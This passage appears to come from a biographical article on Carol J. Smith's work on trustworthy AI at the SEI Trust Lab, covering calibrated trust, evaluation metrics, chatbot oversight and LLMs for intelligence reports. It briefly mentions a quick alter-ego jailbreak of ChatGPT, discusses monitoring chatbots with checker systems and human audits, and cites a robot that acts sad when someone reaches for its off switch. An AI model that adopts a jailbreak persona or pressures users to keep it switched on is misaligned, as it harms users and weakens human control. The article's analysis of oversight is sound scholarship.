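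All eight interviewees thought hazard analysis was important, but only one described a formal process that their company used and tracked. Formal methods were used mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace. Elsewhere people found them slow, and some organisations avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could later blame them for knowing. One interviewee had invented a method and tried it at a company, where colleagues liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for their schedule. The professor taught fault trees but saw no sign that students went on to use them.

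AI made the job harder. A fault tree relies on breaking a system into parts, and analysts often could not see inside a machine-learning model well enough to do that. Some small companies also expected their data scientists to handle all the engineering, and considered failures of the model but not of the whole product.

The researchers called their findings preliminary, and a sample of eight people with an interest in the subject can't show how common any of this is. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, since people who ignore hazards had little reason to take part. Smith's own checklist would face the same shortage of time and incentives in a commercial team.

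The researchers saw an opportunity for UX professionals, who are closest to the people a failure would hurt. They were UX specialists themselves, which may have inclined them toward this view, but one interview gave it some support. A designer on one team was usually left out of conversations about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

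## Leading the Trust Lab, 2023 to the present

Smith most likely became head of the Trust Lab in 2023 and a principal research scientist within a few months of that. Royal-Lawson and Axbom interviewed her for their podcast at UXLx in May 2023, and in an introduction recorded later they called her a senior research scientist who led the lab. Rosenfeld Media's biography for her 7 June talk does not mention the lab. On 12 October the Software Engineering Institute (2023) still called her a senior research scientist in the notes for one of its podcasts. By late February 2024 her keynote slides listed her as "Trust Lab Lead" and "Principal Research Scientist".

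She probably still holds both positions. The newest biography, the Information Architecture Conference's *Carol J. Smith*, lists them and was online in June 2026. The text may be from 2025, because it credits her with ten years of work on AI and autonomous vehicles, and her other biographies say she began that work in 2015. It also explicitly dates the start of her career to 2001. It counts more than 250 talks, nearly double the RSA Conference's figure from early 2020, but the number of cities has hardly changed, so she presumably gave many of the later talks online.

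The lab's size is unclear. Smith's 2024 slides list only one colleague there, Violet Turri, who leads research on explaining AI decisions. The slides credit Anusha Sinha with research on fairness and Eric Heim with research on model uncertainty, but list both only under the wider AI Division. The design researchers Katherine-Marie Robinson and Alex Steiner joined Smith on the October 2023 podcast to discuss measuring trustworthiness, but it is unclear whether they belong to the lab.

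### Calibrated trust

Much of Smith's recent work is based on the idea of calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what a system can do in a given situation. In the abstract for her 2024 keynote, Smith gave the example of a colleague called Robin. Robin has had good results from generative AI on other tasks, so Robin asks it to retrieve some specific wording, which it does badly. After that, Robin may avoid the system even for tasks it would do well. Robin has gone from trusting it too much to trusting it too little, although the system hasn't changed.

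Smith distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's state of mind, which changes with experience and is hard to measure. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and she thinks a team can measure it by asking whether there is evidence that the system is dependable for the job and whether its users know what it can do.

Smith describes calibrated trust in two ways that don't always agree, though. She first describes it as confidence in line with users' "real-time perceptions of trustworthiness", and then as a true understanding of the system's abilities and limits. A user misled by a fluent chatbot meets the first description, because their confidence matches their perceptions, but they would need the understanding in the second to avoid being misled.

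In the 2023 interview Smith said that a system can earn this kind of trust by giving evidence for its recommendations, making clear which situations it handles badly, and letting people turn it off or go back to an earlier version. She thought it best to get this right at the start, because trust is extremely hard to rebuild, particularly when the stakes are high. Distrust also spreads, for example when one hospital worker tells another that she doesn't believe anything the system produces.

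The off switch and the earlier version matter because AI systems can change after release. Smith contrasted them with software that came on CDs, which stayed the same, whether good or bad. An AI system can drift, picking up unwanted patterns or no longer finding the ones it was built to find. Going back a version will undo a bad update, but it won't help much if the outside world has changed. For example, an older version of a fraud detector is no better at spotting a new scam. The team then has to retrain the system or turn it off, and the people who relied on it need another way to do the work.

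### When explanations lower trust

In the interview, Smith disagreed with studies in which people trusted a system less after it showed them more information. She questioned what the systems had shown them and thought an explanation designed for its audience should build trust. She did not name the studies, so readers cannot check her criticism against them.

Her doubts about quality are reasonable. Engineers can use ready-made tools to see which inputs influenced a model, but there is still no standard way to explain a decision to the person it affects. A list of forty weighted variables might put off a loan applicant without helping him judge whether the decision was sound. If a study tested such a list and got poor results, that would mostly be evidence against that particular list.

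But her claim that explanations should not diminish trust is hard to reconcile with calibrated trust. If people trust a system too much, a good explanation ought to lower their trust. Suppose a system is right 70 times in 100 and its users follow its advice 95 times. An explanation that led them to follow it only 75 times would look like a failure on a questionnaire about trust. It would be a success only if most of the 20 additional answers they rejected were wrong. So a study has to record which advice people accept, as well as how much they say they trust the system.

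In 2023 the Department of Defense and the SEI launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which develops ways to test AI systems before the armed forces use them. There were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. An Army laboratory took on developing them for AI-enabled weapons, as Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues describe in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. The centre's subject is very close to Smith's, but neither account mentions her or her lab.

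### Chatbots and human oversight

ChatGPT was about six months old when Smith gave the interview. She complained mainly that it and its rivals presented invented information as confidently as facts. The sentences were grammatical and read well, so people assumed the content was accurate. Some chatbots gave references, but not necessarily for each paragraph or sentence. Many now search the web and attach links to particular claims, which partly addresses her complaint, but readers still have to open a link to see whether it supports the claim.

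She also objected that companies were using the public as testers by releasing systems without proper testing and with few or no safeguards. She described a recent video in which someone told ChatGPT that it was also its own alter ego, and it then gave one restrained answer and one wild one. The trick had taken about two minutes. Her criticism was a little too sweeping, since OpenAI had brought in outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before its release that March, although a few dozen experts can't try everything that millions of users will.

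Royal-Lawson wondered whether every such system would need a second one to check it. Smith thought this might make sense for some uses, but only with people involved, because the two systems could agree and still be completely wrong. She wanted subject experts to review the output and other staff to monitor the system, along with regular audits and some help from automatic monitoring.

Her worry about two systems agreeing is sound. A checker that misses one false answer in ten would remove 90 per cent of the errors if its mistakes were unrelated to the chatbot's. If both learned from similar text, they will probably make some of the same mistakes, and the checker may miss far more false answers. People have weaknesses too. Smith's 2024 slides mention fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests. People also can't read millions of answers a day. In practice,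 her proposal would probably mean that software checks every answer and experts audit a sample, along with whatever the software flags.

When Royal-Lawson asked who decides what is safe, Smith said this should be decided fairly locally. Europeans and Americans have different ideas about privacy, for instance, and she didn't want another country's ethics imposed on her or hers on anyone else. She was sceptical of systems built to do everything. Her advice is awkward to apply to general-purpose chatbots, because she tells designers to start by asking what the goal is and who the users are. A hospital that adapts a chatbot for one task can answer those questions much more easily than the company that built the chatbot.

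### "Letting Go of the Numbers"

Smith's keynote took place at a pattern-recognition conference that ran in Rome from 24 to 26 February 2024. Researchers in that field commonly compare systems by accuracy, the share of answers that are right, and by the F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of a system's alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

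Smith argued that a team can learn very little from such scores about whether a system suits its users. For example, one hypothetical cancer-screening system might have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another the reverse. Both would have an F1 of 0.72, but they would differ in ways that matter a great deal to a hospital. The first would miss four in ten cancers, while the second would miss only one in ten, but four in ten of its alarms would be false.

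Her own example, in the slides for *Letting Go of the Numbers* (Smith, 2024), was an overnight flight from the United States to Rome. It landed more than 20 minutes early and used less fuel, so it went well by the airline's figures. But the passengers had a late meal, less sleep and an uncomfortable night. An airline could measure sleep and meal times too, but it wouldn't know that they mattered on this flight until it asked somebody who had been on board.

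She still considered tests of accuracy, speed and security necessary, but proposed also assessing fairness, explainability, the likelihood of failure, usability and usage. Usage shows whether people have quietly given up on a system, and usability tests and interviews can help explain why.

Sinha's fairness research supplied an example of a system that is right for the wrong reasons. An image classifier correctly labelled pictures of a balance beam but gave the same label to a horizontal bar. It may have learned to recognise gymnasts rather than the equipment. That mistake is harmless, but Smith's slides set it beside an imaginary system that concludes "Carol" organised a protest because she was in town when it happened. An accuracy score would count the balance beam labels as correct without revealing the problem.

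Heim addressed the likelihood of failure. In one picture, a system had detected two cars, one with a confidence of 0.96 and the other with 0.22. An analyst could concentrate on the likelier car and use another sensor to check the doubtful one. This works only if the confidence figures are accurate, so that about 96 in every 100 detections with a confidence of 0.96 are cars. The figures can become inaccurate when a sensor degrades or the input includes something missing from the system's training data.

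To show why the origin of a system's data matters, Smith used the example of the spotted lanternfly, an insect pest whose wingless young look quite different from the adults. A system trained on photographs of adults could score very well when tested on similar photographs and still miss the young. Whether this matters depends on the user, who might be a scientist or a grocer.

Her title is more radical than her argument. Usage and the likelihood of failure can largely be measured with numbers, and an ordinary accuracy score would reveal the lanternfly problem if somebody tested the system on young insects. Interviews and observation add a way to discover which numbers are missing. That is a good reason to do them, but Smith did not compare teams that assessed all five things with teams that relied on scores.

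One of Smith's slides is probably out of date. It listed activities at which people were "(still) better" than machines, including judgement, recognising bias and responding to change. Her source was her 2022 work with Amanda Muller on how people perceive the division of tasks between humans and AI, and perceptions are weak evidence of who does a task better. AI systems have also improved a great deal since then.

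### Language models for intelligence reports

Two months after the keynote, Smith was one of twelve SEI authors of a three-page paper on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Assessing LLMs for High Stakes Applications* (Gallagher, Ratchford and colleagues, 2024) examines what it would take to develop, run and assess such models for writing intelligence reports. It was scheduled for presentation in Lisbon on 17 April. The paper identifies challenges but does not report a controlled experiment.

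Gallagher and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were not trustworthy, secure or reliable enough for high-stakes work. They were concerned about unverified data and data leakage. They also had difficulty fine-tuning models (training them further on specialised material), running them at scale, reproducing results and judging how good the output was. They wanted researchers to prioritise better tests and metrics.

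Smith co-authored a paper calling for better metrics soon after telling an audience to let go of some of theirs. The two positions are compatible if the new metrics include the judgement of the analysts who read the reports. There is no account of which parts of the paper she wrote.

The work may have come out of the Mayflower Project, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sponsored at the SEI from May to September 2023 to explore uses of language models in intelligence. Shannon Gallagher, the paper's first author, discussed that project's findings on an SEI podcast, which makes the connection likely but not certain. Much of the same team, without Smith, later wrote *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Report Summarization* (2025). They had limited computing power, and some of their documents, which came from national archives, had no reference summaries to compare with the model's.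 This is an example of the assessment problem, because without a reference summary a team needs another way to tell whether the model left out something important.

Newer models have made the 2024 paper's assessment of the technology out of date. According to NSPDI's *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* (2026), the strongest models can write good summaries even of scientific papers, but cost and dependence on outside providers make them impractical for very large collections. Some of the difficulty of working at scale therefore remains, even with models far better than those the SEI team studied.

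American intelligence organisations are adopting language models before all the problems have been solved. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton thesis, describes them as "racing to integrate" the models and argues that intelligence has its own requirements, which conflict with how the models tend to behave. The agencies' haste shows that they expect the models to be useful, but not that analysts can rely on them.

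### Talks and standards work since 2024

Smith has continued to speak to designers about generative AI. In 2024 she gave a talk at UXPA Boston on whether it can be trustworthy by design. In 2025 she took part in the Information Architecture Conference, whose presenter list describes her as leading SEI research to make AI more trustworthy. According to an unsigned session description from the Information Architecture Conference, probably hers, information architects' work would become more important as AI spread, and they should help build systems that add to people's abilities instead of replacing them. There is little other public evidence of her work in 2025 and 2026.

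Her ICSE profile also lists her as a member of a working group at IEEE, the international engineers' association. The group's proposed standard, P7008, deals with "nudges" by robots and AI systems, which IEEE defines as open or hidden suggestions or manipulations meant to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. A robot nudges a patient when it reminds her to take her pills or acts sad when she reaches for its off switch. The standard would require organisations to follow a set process for designing and monitoring such systems, and to keep records showing that they had tried to prevent harm.

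IEEE approved the project in June 2017, and the standard was still a draft in August 2026, according to IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*. Smith's contribution is unknown.
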